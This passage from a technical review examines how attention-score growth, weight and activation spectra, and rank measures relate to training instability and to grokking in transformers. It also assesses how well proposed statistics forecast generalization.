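Training can break down if attention scores, also called attention logits, grow too fast. These are separate from the output logits whose rounding causes slingshots. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, found that unstable training coincided with very low attention entropy in image, speech and translation models. In the two-position example, entropy falls from 0.69 when attention is even to 0.58 at a score gap of 1 and 0.09 at a gap of 4.

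Attention entropy has a proven lower bound that falls exponentially as the largest singular value of the combined query-key matrix grows. The actual entropy also depends on the inputs, so it can stay above this bound.

An intervention gives better evidence that sharp attention causes the instability. Zhai and colleagues multiplied all the attention scores of an image classifier by ten during training. When they did this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still warming up, attention entropy dropped to near zero and training became unstable. When they did it at epoch 50, the model recovered but ended with lower accuracy than one trained without the change.

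Their remedy divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value and multiplies the result by a single trainable number. Seven of eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warm-up diverged under the standard method. All eight trained successfully with the remedy, which replaced the normalization layers.

In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced the problem in small language models by raising the learning rate. Their results suggest that attention scores grew because queries and keys became longer rather than better aligned. *QUEST* (2026) describes how this growth can reinforce itself. A longer key attracts more attention from every position, and if that reduces the loss, training lengthens the related queries too.

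In Wortsman and colleagues' experiments, every run with a maximum attention score above 10,000 diverged. From the trend across model sizes, they predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would exceed 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.01, and when they trained it, it diverged. They also forced large scores on a 10-million-parameter model. Its loss worsened at around 1,000, and by 10,000 it predicted text less well than a model that uses only the previous word.

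However, the instability also occurred when the softmax was replaced with a function that treats each attention score separately, so entropy collapse cannot be the whole cause. Large scores seem to be the more basic problem, and a softmax turns them into collapsed attention.

### Normalization and clipping

Wortsman and colleagues could train a 1.2-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3 with query-key normalization. Normalization limits the scores of a 64-dimensional head to 8, but many versions multiply the normalized queries and keys by trainable scales, which can raise the limit. The largest score in the vision network of *DriveZero* (2026), a self-driving system, was 5,125 even with normalization.

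*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a language model with about a trillion parameters, uses clipping instead. The model's attention stores keys in compressed form, which makes normalization impractical. After each step, the method checks the largest score S in each head. If S exceeds a threshold τ, it multiplies the head's query and key matrices by √(τ/S). With a threshold of 100 and a score of 400, both matrices halve and the score returns to 100. (For this model's compressed attention, the rule differs slightly between parts of the head.)

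The Kimi team trained with Muon, an optimizer that makes the singular values of each update nearly equal. In a test model with 53 billion parameters and no clipping, the maximum attention score soon passed 1,000. In the full model, it rose quickly to the clipping threshold of 100, stayed there for about 30% of training and then fell below it without further clipping. The plateau therefore reflects only the threshold the team chose. The full model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens with no loss spikes.

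Clipping does not always keep training stable. In *Controlling changes to attention logits*, Anson and Aitchison (2025) compared methods on models with about a billion parameters, trained with Muon for 5,000 steps. At their highest learning rate, 0.03, training was unstable with clipping but stable with query-key normalization. They also got stable training by lowering the learning rate of the query weights as the key weights grew, and vice versa, which limits how fast attention scores change rather than how large they get. In *Musec* (2026), clipping also failed to prevent divergence at the highest learning rate tested.

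A large score is not always a sign of trouble. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured a maximum score of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a widely used open model. Between 26 and 28 of its heads had scores above 100. These were "attention sink" heads, which send most of their attention to a token that carries little information. Wortsman and colleagues forced large scores on the whole network, which may be why their model had trouble at a lower value. The maximum over all heads can reflect only a few unusual heads.

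### Whether the curves mark a learned ability

Some concentration of attention seems to accompany learning. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* also trained three models with LayerNorm after each block instead of before it. Two stopped improving early, and their attention stayed almost even. The third learned, and its attention became concentrated in the deeper of the sampled layers. The comparison holds the settings fixed, but it only distinguishes a model that learned from two that learned very little.

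Abilities that appear later in training are harder to connect to these curves, partly because norms can keep growing even when nothing useful changes. *Learnable Multipliers* (2026) reports that the outputs of attention and feedforward layers keep growing late in training, and attributes this to drift in a direction that normalization cancels out.

A single model can also learn both right and wrong rules while its norm grows. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a model on 100 million words and tested it on 67 types of grammatical contrast. On 34 types it preferred the correct sentences from early in training, on 24 it preferred the incorrect ones throughout, and on the other nine it switched from incorrect to correct. Most of these preferences had formed by about step 6,000 of 30,800. The total norm has only one value at each step, so it cannot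 distinguish the rules the model got right from those it got wrong. Similarly, Murty and colleagues found that attention sparsity grew whether or not their models learned the correct rule.

Trends from small models may not carry over to full pretraining. *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry* (2026) found that in small character-level models, queries steadily spread over more directions relative to keys. The same trend appeared in only one of six series of public checkpoints. The effective rank of the query-key product and the attention entropy moved together more often, but not in every model family.

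Measurements of individual heads look more promising. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied a task on which Pythia-160M first falls below chance and then recovers. One head gave 0.9% of its attention to the second mention of a repeated item at step 2,000, when performance was lowest, and 85% at step 3,000, during the recovery. In Pythia-410M, the equivalent figure rose from 6% to 72% and later fell to 34%. These changes are far more specific than a change in total norm. But the researchers chose each head for its behavior in the finished model and then traced it back through training. To use a head as a marker, they would have to choose it in one training run and check whether its attention also tracks the recovery in another.

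## Weight spectra across language-model checkpoints

The total norm does not measure how a language model's weights are arranged, so several groups have computed singular values from checkpoints saved during pretraining. They used models they trained themselves as well as public families such as Pythia and OLMo. The singular values change a lot early in training and more slowly later, but it is hard to connect either set of changes to a particular improvement in the model.

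### When the shape of the spectrum settles

In *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two GPT-2 models (124 and 355 million parameters) and two LLaMA-type models (0.5 and 2 billion). They divided each matrix's singular values by their sum and called the result the singular distribution. These fractions, which are also used to compute the effective rank, describe the spectrum's shape but not its scale.

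The singular values came close to their final proportions early in training, as measured by cosine similarity, while the weights approached their final state only gradually. Zhang and colleagues also measured how far the distribution of singular values moved between successive measurements. In the smaller GPT-2 model, this movement peaked at about 0.01 during the first 1,000 steps, while the validation loss fell from about 10 to 4. The movement then dropped to about 0.0001, and the loss improved slowly after that. The other models showed the same two phases.

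The boundary between the phases therefore coincides with a bend in the loss curve. In the longest GPT-2 run, it comes after about 0.5 billion of 10.7 billion tokens, well after learning-rate warmup ends at step 250. The curves bend gradually, so the boundary's position is approximate. The run passes through its text about once, with no small training set for the model to memorize first, so the bend is not a delayed jump in generalization.

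Cosine similarity makes a spectrum's shape seem to settle earlier than it does. Singular values are never negative and are sorted from largest to smallest, so even very different spectra look similar. The spectrum 4, 2, 1, 1 has a similarity of 0.85 with four equal values, whereas two unrelated random matrices have a similarity near 0. Small movements can also accumulate. For 768 equal singular values, the singular distribution is a vector of length 0.036, so a few hundred movements of 0.0001 in the same direction could add up to a change about as large as the vector itself.

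Zhang and colleagues attribute the settling of the spectrum to norm growth. As the singular values grow, a step of the same size changes their proportions less, which limits the change to roughly the learning rate divided by the norm. They prove this for a one-layer, single-head transformer trained by gradient descent without weight decay, assuming that the norms keep growing. They also prove that the loss can then fall only slowly, and they call the settled spectrum a bottleneck. However, both limits follow from the growing norm, so the proof does not show that the settled spectrum slows the fall in loss. The proof also assumes that the model eventually ranks the correct answer first at every position, which is unrealistic for ordinary text.

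Zhang and colleagues' experiments are also hard to reconcile with a bottleneck. Cutting the learning rate tenfold reduced the movement at once, yet the loss began to fall faster again. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, weight decay increased the movement and lowered the final loss. Replacing AdamW with Muon made the movement about ten times smaller and also lowered the loss. They accept that less movement doesn't mean a better model.

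### Norm peaks and power-law tails

In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) followed pretraining much further. They trained 1-billion-parameter models with the OLMo 2 architecture on 20, 100 and 400 billion tokens. They also analyzed public OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, trained on 4 to 5 trillion tokens. Among the 1-billion-parameter models, the matrix norms and largest singular values peaked at around 100 billion tokens.

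These are separate runs, each with a complete learning-rate schedule, so the peak does not show that any one model's norm rose and then fell. The training settings could also produce the peak. The table applies the random-walk calculation used earlier for Ding's model to the settings of these runs, assuming an initial RMS weight of 0.02. The last column gives the share of the initial weights that would remain after weight decay.

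| Training tokens | Steps | Predicted RMS weight | Initial weights remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 9,500 | 0.027 | 81% |
| 100 billion | 48,000 | 0.033 | 35% |
| 400 billion | 191,000 | 0.025 | 1.5% |

The prediction, which uses no information about the text, peaks at 100 billion tokens. The shortest run ends before the norm can level off, while the longest spends many steps at low learning rates, which let the norm shrink. The data also differ between runs, because the 400-billion-token run repeats a 100-billion-token sample.

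Borodin and colleagues then compared the spectra with heavy-tailed self-regularization theory. The attention heads' spectra had begun to form a power-law tail by 20 billion tokens, the shortest run they trained. From 100 billion tokens on, these spectra developed outliers and several narrow peaks, so a single power law describes them poorly. The heads of the public 7- and 13-billion-parameter models had similar spectra, but the researchers examined these models only at the end of pretraining.

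The feedforward (MLP) blocks stayed closer to a power law, although their fit also worsened with more training. Weight decay may explain some of the change in shape, since it removes most of the initial random weights between the shortest and longest runs.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that the spectrum settles within the first billion tokens. But Borodin and colleagues analyzed each attention head separately, while Zhang and colleagues analyzed whole projection matrices, where the peaks of individual heads could blur together. Cosine similarity could also miss narrow peaks.

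Borodin and colleagues conclude that a power-law tail is necessary but not sufficient for a model to improve. The evidence that it is not sufficient is good, since the tail was already present at 20 billion tokens and the models trained on more text did better on language tests. The claim that it is necessary is much weaker, because all the trained models they examined had such tails and they had none without one to compare. Mason-Williams and colleagues' small image classifiers also learned well with fixed spectra whose alphas were as high as 18–20, values at which the tail is hardly heavy.

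### Learning mathematics without new singular values

In the same paper, Borodin and colleagues continued training pretrained models on mathematical text, which improved their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The singular values barely changed. When the researchers restored the singular values of each attention and feedforward matrix to what they were before the mathematical training, but kept the new singular directions, accuracy stayed the same.

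The models therefore learned mathematics mainly by rotating their singular directions, and they could improve without a change in any matrix's norm, rank or alpha. However, this continued training started at a tenth of the original peak learning rate, so the spectrum may matter more early in pretraining.

The singular values still matter to the finished model. Randomly shuffling all of them among the existing directions reduced the model's quality almost to zero, but shuffling only those in the bulk of the spectrum did little damage.

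A power-law fit was also a poor guide to which attention heads had learned the mathematics. Borodin and colleagues ranked the heads, reset them to their state before the mathematical training in both ranked and reverse order, and compared the accuracy lost in each case. In the 1-billion-parameter model, ranking heads by how well their spectra fit a power law gave a difference of only 0.9, compared with 0 for a random ranking. Ranking them by the effect of resetting each head on its own gave 19.1.

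### Pythia and the effect of training data

In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis computed spectra for public Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. To compare sizes, he used the feedforward block in the seventh layer, which all four models have. Its singular values grew unequally and later contracted. The pattern was similar at every size, although a smaller share of singular values grew large in the 2.8-billion-parameter model than in the 410-million-parameter one.

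The rank curves resemble those from his smaller networks, but a falling learning rate can explain both the contraction and the late fall in Pythia's weight scale. The comparison also does not relate the spectra to when the models learned particular skills.

Other weight statistics can stay almost constant while a model learns. In *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, Ding (2026) fitted a Weibull distribution to the sizes of individual weights, leaving out the largest and smallest 10%. Random Gaussian weights give a shape parameter of about 1.20. Across 12 released models, the median for feedforward matrices was between 1.186 and 1.204. In five Pythia models with public initial checkpoints, the shape parameter of these matrices barely changed, although training moved and rotated them considerably. Separately stored query and key matrices changed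 more, which resembles the difference between attention and feedforward spectra in OLMo 2.

Training otherwise similar models on different data can show how the data affect rank. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained four 254-million-parameter models on about 100 billion tokens of web text. Three of them had first trained on about 2.5 billion tokens of artificial data: formal logical derivations, bracket languages, or simple algorithms such as sorting. The fourth started its web-text training from random weights.

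During training on the artificial data, stable rank kept falling in the logic model, but dropped only briefly in the other two before levelling off. The data therefore changed how the spectrum developed, although sequence lengths also differed between tasks. During the later training on web text, the stable rank of the attention matrices dropped sharply, then gradually levelled off. The model that started from random weights began with a higher stable rank than the other three because their spectra had already moved away from random initialization.

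The early drop probably happened because a few strong directions grew. Weight decay was too weak to explain it. At the settings Cheng and colleagues used, decay would remove only about 17% of the initial weights over the whole run on web text. In the grokking transformers, by contrast, it removed most of the initial weights within a few thousand steps.

Lower stable rank also did not guarantee better performance. On 17 tasks covering skills such as word formation and reading comprehension, the logic model scored 87.4%, the bracket model 80.3%, the model without artificial data 77.3% and the algorithm model 76.8%. The algorithm model had started training on web text with a lower stable rank than the model without artificial data, but it did not score higher. Scores on these tasks kept improving long after stable rank had begun to level off. Each result comes from a single full-length run,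 so small differences could be due to chance.

### Activation spectra behave differently

Activations have spectra too, but these depend on the input text as well as the weights. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fed many passages into OLMo and Pythia checkpoints and recorded the final-layer activations at each passage's last token. They applied the effective-rank formula to the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix. The result, called RankMe, is high when the activations vary in many directions.

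RankMe changed in three phases. It fell rapidly while the learning rate was warming up, and early checkpoints produced repetitive text. It then rose two- to threefold, while the Pythia models' predictions grew closer to the frequencies of short word sequences in the training text. Later it fell again, and most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, came during this phase. Li and colleagues describe these links as correlational.

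They reproduced the later rise and fall in a simple linear model trained with cross-entropy. The fall occurred only when some answers were much more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than possible answers. It disappeared when they used squared error instead.

Activation rank depends on the inputs as well as the weights, so it can change while a weight matrix stays fixed. Cheng and colleagues measured both kinds of rank in the same training runs. They found that the stable rank of the attention weights dropped and levelled off, while the RankMe of the activations rose and then fell.

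In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) measured the effective rank of the unembedding matrix and of the activations that feed into it across 108 small OLMo-style models. The matrix's rank varied widely with the training settings, while the activations' rank was higher and varied much less. A three-phase curve in activation rank is therefore not evidence of three phases in the weights.

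### How far the small-network findings carry over

Weight decay lowered rank in the grokking transformers, but Kulkarni and colleagues found that stronger decay kept the unembedding matrix's effective rank higher. They suggest that decay stops a few directions from dominating, much as it did in Mehendale and Chopra's one-layer network. Smaller batches, however, lowered rank, as Galanti and colleagues found in image classifiers. Any rule about how regularization affects rank therefore has to specify the layer and the kind of training.

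Late in pretraining, Pythia-14M's loss got worse just as the effective rank of its unembedding matrix dropped sharply, but this single run doesn't establish that low rank caused the damage. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter OLMo model with nearly the same configuration, and neither change occurred. When they trained it on fewer tokens with smaller batches, its rank fell substantially, but its loss did not get worse. The speed of the drop may still matter, since the rank fell much more gradually than in Pythia-14M.

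Most pretraining studies lack comparisons of this kind. They often have one run per model size, and their checkpoints can be far apart. Cheng and colleagues saved checkpoints every 2,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, so much of an early change could happen between two checkpoints. Borodin and colleagues used three training lengths, which is not enough to determine when a peak or tail first appeared within a run.

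Language models also learn different skills at different times, while the overall loss falls fairly smoothly, so there is no single moment of generalization to compare with the spectrum. The second fall in rank that Mehendale and Chopra linked to grokking therefore has no clear counterpart in these studies. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose suddenly in the Pythia models, so it may offer a better test. A study could compute weight spectra at closely spaced checkpoints around that rise, in models that share a learning-rate schedule but reach the rise at different times. This would show whether any change in the weights coincides with learning the skill or just follows the schedule.

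## Tests of the statistics as predictors

Predicting the jump in test accuracy is harder than finding a curve that bends near it after the run is over, because the prediction rule has to be fixed before anyone knows when, or whether, the network will generalize. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that although their progress measures rose fairly smoothly before grokking, they had no general way to predict when it would happen.

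Salah and Yevick (2025), in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, propose several statistics for forecasting grokking in a small network that learns addition modulo 53. For one of them, they repeatedly switched off a random 30% of units and measured the variance in test accuracy. The variance peaked during grokking, but they read this from finished curves and did not set a threshold. A peak can be recognized only after it has passed. A peak during grokking is also unsurprising, because accuracy has little room to vary when it is near 0% or 100%.

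### Lead time, false alarms and censoring

Suppose an alarm goes off when the weight norm falls below 50, and five networks train for up to 20,000 steps each.

| Network | Alarm | Grokking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 9,000 | Lead time of 3,000 steps |
| B | 8,000 | 7,500 | 500 steps too late |
| C | None | 11,000 | Missed |
| D | 7,000 | Not by 20,000 | False alarm |
| E | None | Not by 20,000 | Correctly silent |

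The lead time is the grokking step minus the alarm step. Here the alarm came before grokking in one of three grokking runs, and its false-alarm rate was one in two. Lead time means little without the false-alarm rate, because an alarm that goes off at step 1 of every run has the longest possible lead time.

Network D might also grok if training continued. A run that stops before the event is called censored. If D grokked at step 31,000, its false alarm would become a correct one with a lead of 24,000 steps, and the average grokking time would rise from about 9,200 steps to 14,600. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) therefore separates censored runs from runs that have learned the wrong structure and from runs whose setup prevents them from learning the ability.

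### A forecast from spectral entropy

In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast grokking from a network's activations. They trained ten one-layer transformers on 20% of the table for addition modulo 97. Every 200 steps, they recorded the activations just before the output layer for 512 training examples and computed the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. From these eigenvalues they calculated the entropy that defines effective rank, then divided it by log 128, its maximum for 128 dimensions. This normalized spectral entropy, H̃, is 1 when the activations vary equally in every direction and 0 when they vary along only one. H̃ fell from about 0.78 early in training to 0.609 at grokking, which means the activations' effective rank fell from about 44 to about 19.

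The proposed threshold of 0.609 is the average entropy at grokking in the same ten runs, so it was not fixed in advance. The individual values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so some networks grokked before their entropy fell to the threshold. Three of five further runs also grokked with entropy still above it. The reported average lead of 1,020 steps comes from a different rule, which detects a drop of more than 0.05 within about 1,000 steps. When the task was composing rearrangements of five objects, this rule gave advance warning in only five of ten runs.

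All ten main runs grokked, so they cannot provide a false-alarm rate. A separate experiment suggests that false alarms may occur. In a fully connected network learning addition modulo 41, entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, but test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps.

To forecast the number of steps remaining, the researchers fitted the formula

245,000 × (H̃ − 0.609)^1.65.

At an entropy of 0.70, the formula predicts about 4,700 more steps before grokking. It explained about half of the variation in remaining time, while a similar formula based on the weight norm explained only 7%. But the paper does not compare the entropy formula with the simplest forecast, which is the average grokking time minus the steps already taken.

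That comparison matters because the formula gives about 13,300 steps at an entropy of 0.78, close to the average grokking time of 14,360. Early forecasts may therefore do little more than repeat the average. The reported warning time of 12,370 steps starts at the first forecast within 20% of the correct answer, which nobody could identify during training. The reported error of about 4% applies just before grokking, when a forecast of immediate grokking would be almost exactly right. For an individual run, the researchers give a 95% prediction interval of about ±6,000 steps.

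### Entropy, norm and the delay

In the same study, the researchers also blended each example's activations with those of another example, in a 90:10 ratio, before computing the loss at each training step. The average grokking time rose from 14,360 steps to 19,420. They then repeated the experiment in 30 runs, rescaling the weights so that the norm followed the same path as in the unmodified runs. Of these, 28 grokked within 50,000 steps, taking 22,664 steps on average. Because the delay persisted when the norm was matched, Truong and colleagues attribute it to entropy rather than the norm.

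The delay itself is well supported. The average understates it because it excludes the two censored runs. Counting each as 50,000 steps, the lowest possible value, raises the average to about 24,500.

It is less clear that entropy caused the delay, because blending does not directly change it. If examples are paired at random, blending turns the covariance matrix Σ into roughly

(0.9² + 0.1²) Σ = 0.82 Σ,

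which has the same entropy. But blending also adds part of an unrelated example to every prediction. That makes the training task noisier and could delay generalization on its own. The researchers concede that they did not rule out side effects on the gradients or the optimizer. They also describe blending as keeping entropy above the threshold, yet all ten networks in the first experiment grokked. If that description is right, a network can generalize without crossing the threshold.

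These results are compatible with the clamp experiments, where a higher norm delayed grokking. The blending experiment showed that something else could also cause a delay when the norm was matched, but it did not rule out an effect of the norm. The norm might act through entropy, if larger weights slow the reorganization of the activations. Measuring entropy in networks clamped at several norms would test this.

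### Alarms from the probabilities of correct answers

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, report both false alarms and lead times. They trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 for up to 6,000 steps. Every two steps, they recorded the log-probability of the correct answer for each of 100 fixed training examples and summarized the distribution with 19 quantiles.

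Wang and colleagues fitted a linear model of how the quantiles change over time within each 500-step window, a method called dynamic mode decomposition. The residual is the model's relative error in reconstructing the window, and it is small while the network's outputs change in a simple, regular way. The main alarm goes off when the residual exceeds ten times the run's own baseline for two windows in a row. They chose this criterion as a rule of thumb and tested it, along with other thresholds, on new random seeds.

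| Threshold | Grokking runs detected | False alarms | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, one window | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 |
| 10 times baseline, two windows | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 |
| 20 times baseline, one window | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not given |

The main rule's 95% interval for the median lead is 142 to 2,426 steps. The fifth grokking run also set off the alarm, but only after it had grokked, and including it lowers the median lead to 574 steps. On another set of seeds, with 5 grokking and 11 non-grokking runs, the same rule raised no alarms. The residual may respond to grokking, but this rule does not reliably warn of it.

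The non-grokking runs are also a weak control group. In the main experiments, networks with a decay coefficient of 1 generalized, so the non-grokking runs had weaker decay, and the alarm may partly detect the decay setting. Without decay, some seeds generalized only after more than 500,000 steps, over 80 times the training budget, so some of the "non-grokking" runs would probably have generalized with more training.

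A sweep of 20 runs used four seeds at each of five decay coefficients from 0 to 2. At coefficients of 1 and 2, the residual peaked at roughly the same time as test accuracy rose. In a separate analysis with a coefficient of 1, the peak came later, near step 4,370, after test accuracy had reached 99% near step 3,390. Only the residual's rise before its peak could therefore give advance warning. The peak's height does not predict grokking either, because it was greatest in the runs without decay, which did not grok within the budget.

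Wang and colleagues also compared the residual with the weight norm, scoring each run by the highest value each statistic reached. They report the AUROC, the chance that a random grokking run scores higher than a random non-grokking one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUROC was 0.98 for the norm and 0.41 for the residual, although the residual's AUROC was 0.93 in the main test, which used a score based on the alarm rule.

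The norm probably did well at identifying which runs were likely to grok because the two groups had different weight decay. It did badly at predicting when they would grok. With thresholds set to allow 50% false alarms on other seeds, it gave no warning in any of four grokking runs, while the residual gave a warning in three, with a median lead of about 270 steps.

### Rank keeps falling after the accuracy jump

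Another reason rank may be a poor predictor is that much of its fall can come after a network has generalized. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) trained fully connected networks on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps, holding the norm at several multiples of its usual value at grokking. Truong dated grokking to the first step with 90% test accuracy and computed the embedding's effective rank from its squared singular values.

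In the networks that grokked fastest on addition, effective rank was about 50 at grokking and later fell to about 7. Across the settings that fully generalized, rank took a median of 17,000–18,000 steps after grokking to complete 90% of its remaining fall, about as long as the networks had taken to grok.

Comparing networks by their rank at grokking can be misleading. Networks held at 1.00 and 1.05 times the usual norm had ranks of about 46 and 48 when they grokked, so they seemed to have found similarly complex solutions. By the end of training, their ranks were about 42 and 12. The networks held at 1.00 had levelled off near 99% test accuracy, and their embeddings never compressed.

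The problem also occurs in unclamped networks and with other rank measures. In networks trained on addition with ordinary weight decay, effective rank at grokking was about 2.5 times its final value. The participation ratio, another measure of how evenly the singular values are spread, was 2.2 times its final value, and stable rank was 1.4–1.7 times. In one-layer transformers, effective rank at grokking was typically 1.3–1.5 times its final value.

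Truong presents the lag as a correction to Yunis's finding that rank and test loss drop together. The lag is easier to reconcile with Mehendale and Chopra's result that rank fell fastest about 900 steps after grokking, because Truong timed the end of the fall rather than its steepest point.

The timing also depended on LayerNorm. In a smaller set of runs, a transformer without LayerNorm had completed 87% of its fall in rank by the time it grokked. Adding LayerNorm cut this to 25%.

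The final rank can also be misleading if training stops too early. In some networks with a decay coefficient of 0.5, rank levelled off near 22 after grokking, then fell to about 4 as the weight norm roughly doubled. Truong reports an earlier mistake caused by testing too few settings. For addition, the correlation between the held norm and the time at which rank settled was 0.95 across five norms but 0.29 across nine.

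### Comparing alarms on the same runs

No published study seems to have tested the norm, the rank of the weights and alpha as alarms on the same runs. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* compares alpha with the norm but does not test alarms with preset thresholds and false-alarm rates.

*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) compares the weight norm with the ILDR statistic, using thresholds chosen beforehand on a single seed. ILDR is the average squared distance between the centres of different answers' activations, divided by the average squared spread around each centre. It crosses its threshold when it reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. The norm, calculated here by adding up each weight array's norm, crosses its threshold when it falls below 75% of its value at that step.

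In eight transformers learning multiplication modulo 97, the ILDR alarm came an average of 950 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, and the norm alarm came 450 steps after it did. But in a single run on rearrangements of five objects, the norm alarm came 12,600 steps before grokking. Every run in these comparisons grokked, so Golwala could not estimate a false-alarm rate.

ILDR also requires labelled test examples, which could be used to measure test accuracy directly. In five further runs, test accuracy 200 steps after the ILDR alarm was between 7% and 99%, already well above the 1% expected by chance. An alarm set off by a small rise in test accuracy might have given much the same warning.

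Howe tested alarms more strictly, on 466 grokking runs, using thresholds set on training runs to allow at most 5% false alarms. In image classifiers, a norm alarm gave advance warning in ordinary runs, but its median lead fell to zero when Howe held the norm at values where ordinary runs do not generalize. A label-free statistic based on the spectrum initially seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but in a confirmation test planned in advance, it raised false alarms and mostly detected the experimental intervention. In modular arithmetic, no alarm met the 5% limit.

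A more specific signal worked better in small language models. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings on an artificial language, and they learned to continue repeated sequences by copying. An attention head that attends to the previous token formed before copying emerged, and an alarm based on this head gave a median of 975 steps of warning. An alarm based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

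The attention-head alarm did not go off in ten runs without repeated sequences, where copying could not develop. But it went off in all ten such runs when Howe changed the language so that looking at the previous token was useful for another reason. Also requiring an early sign of copying removed these false alarms.
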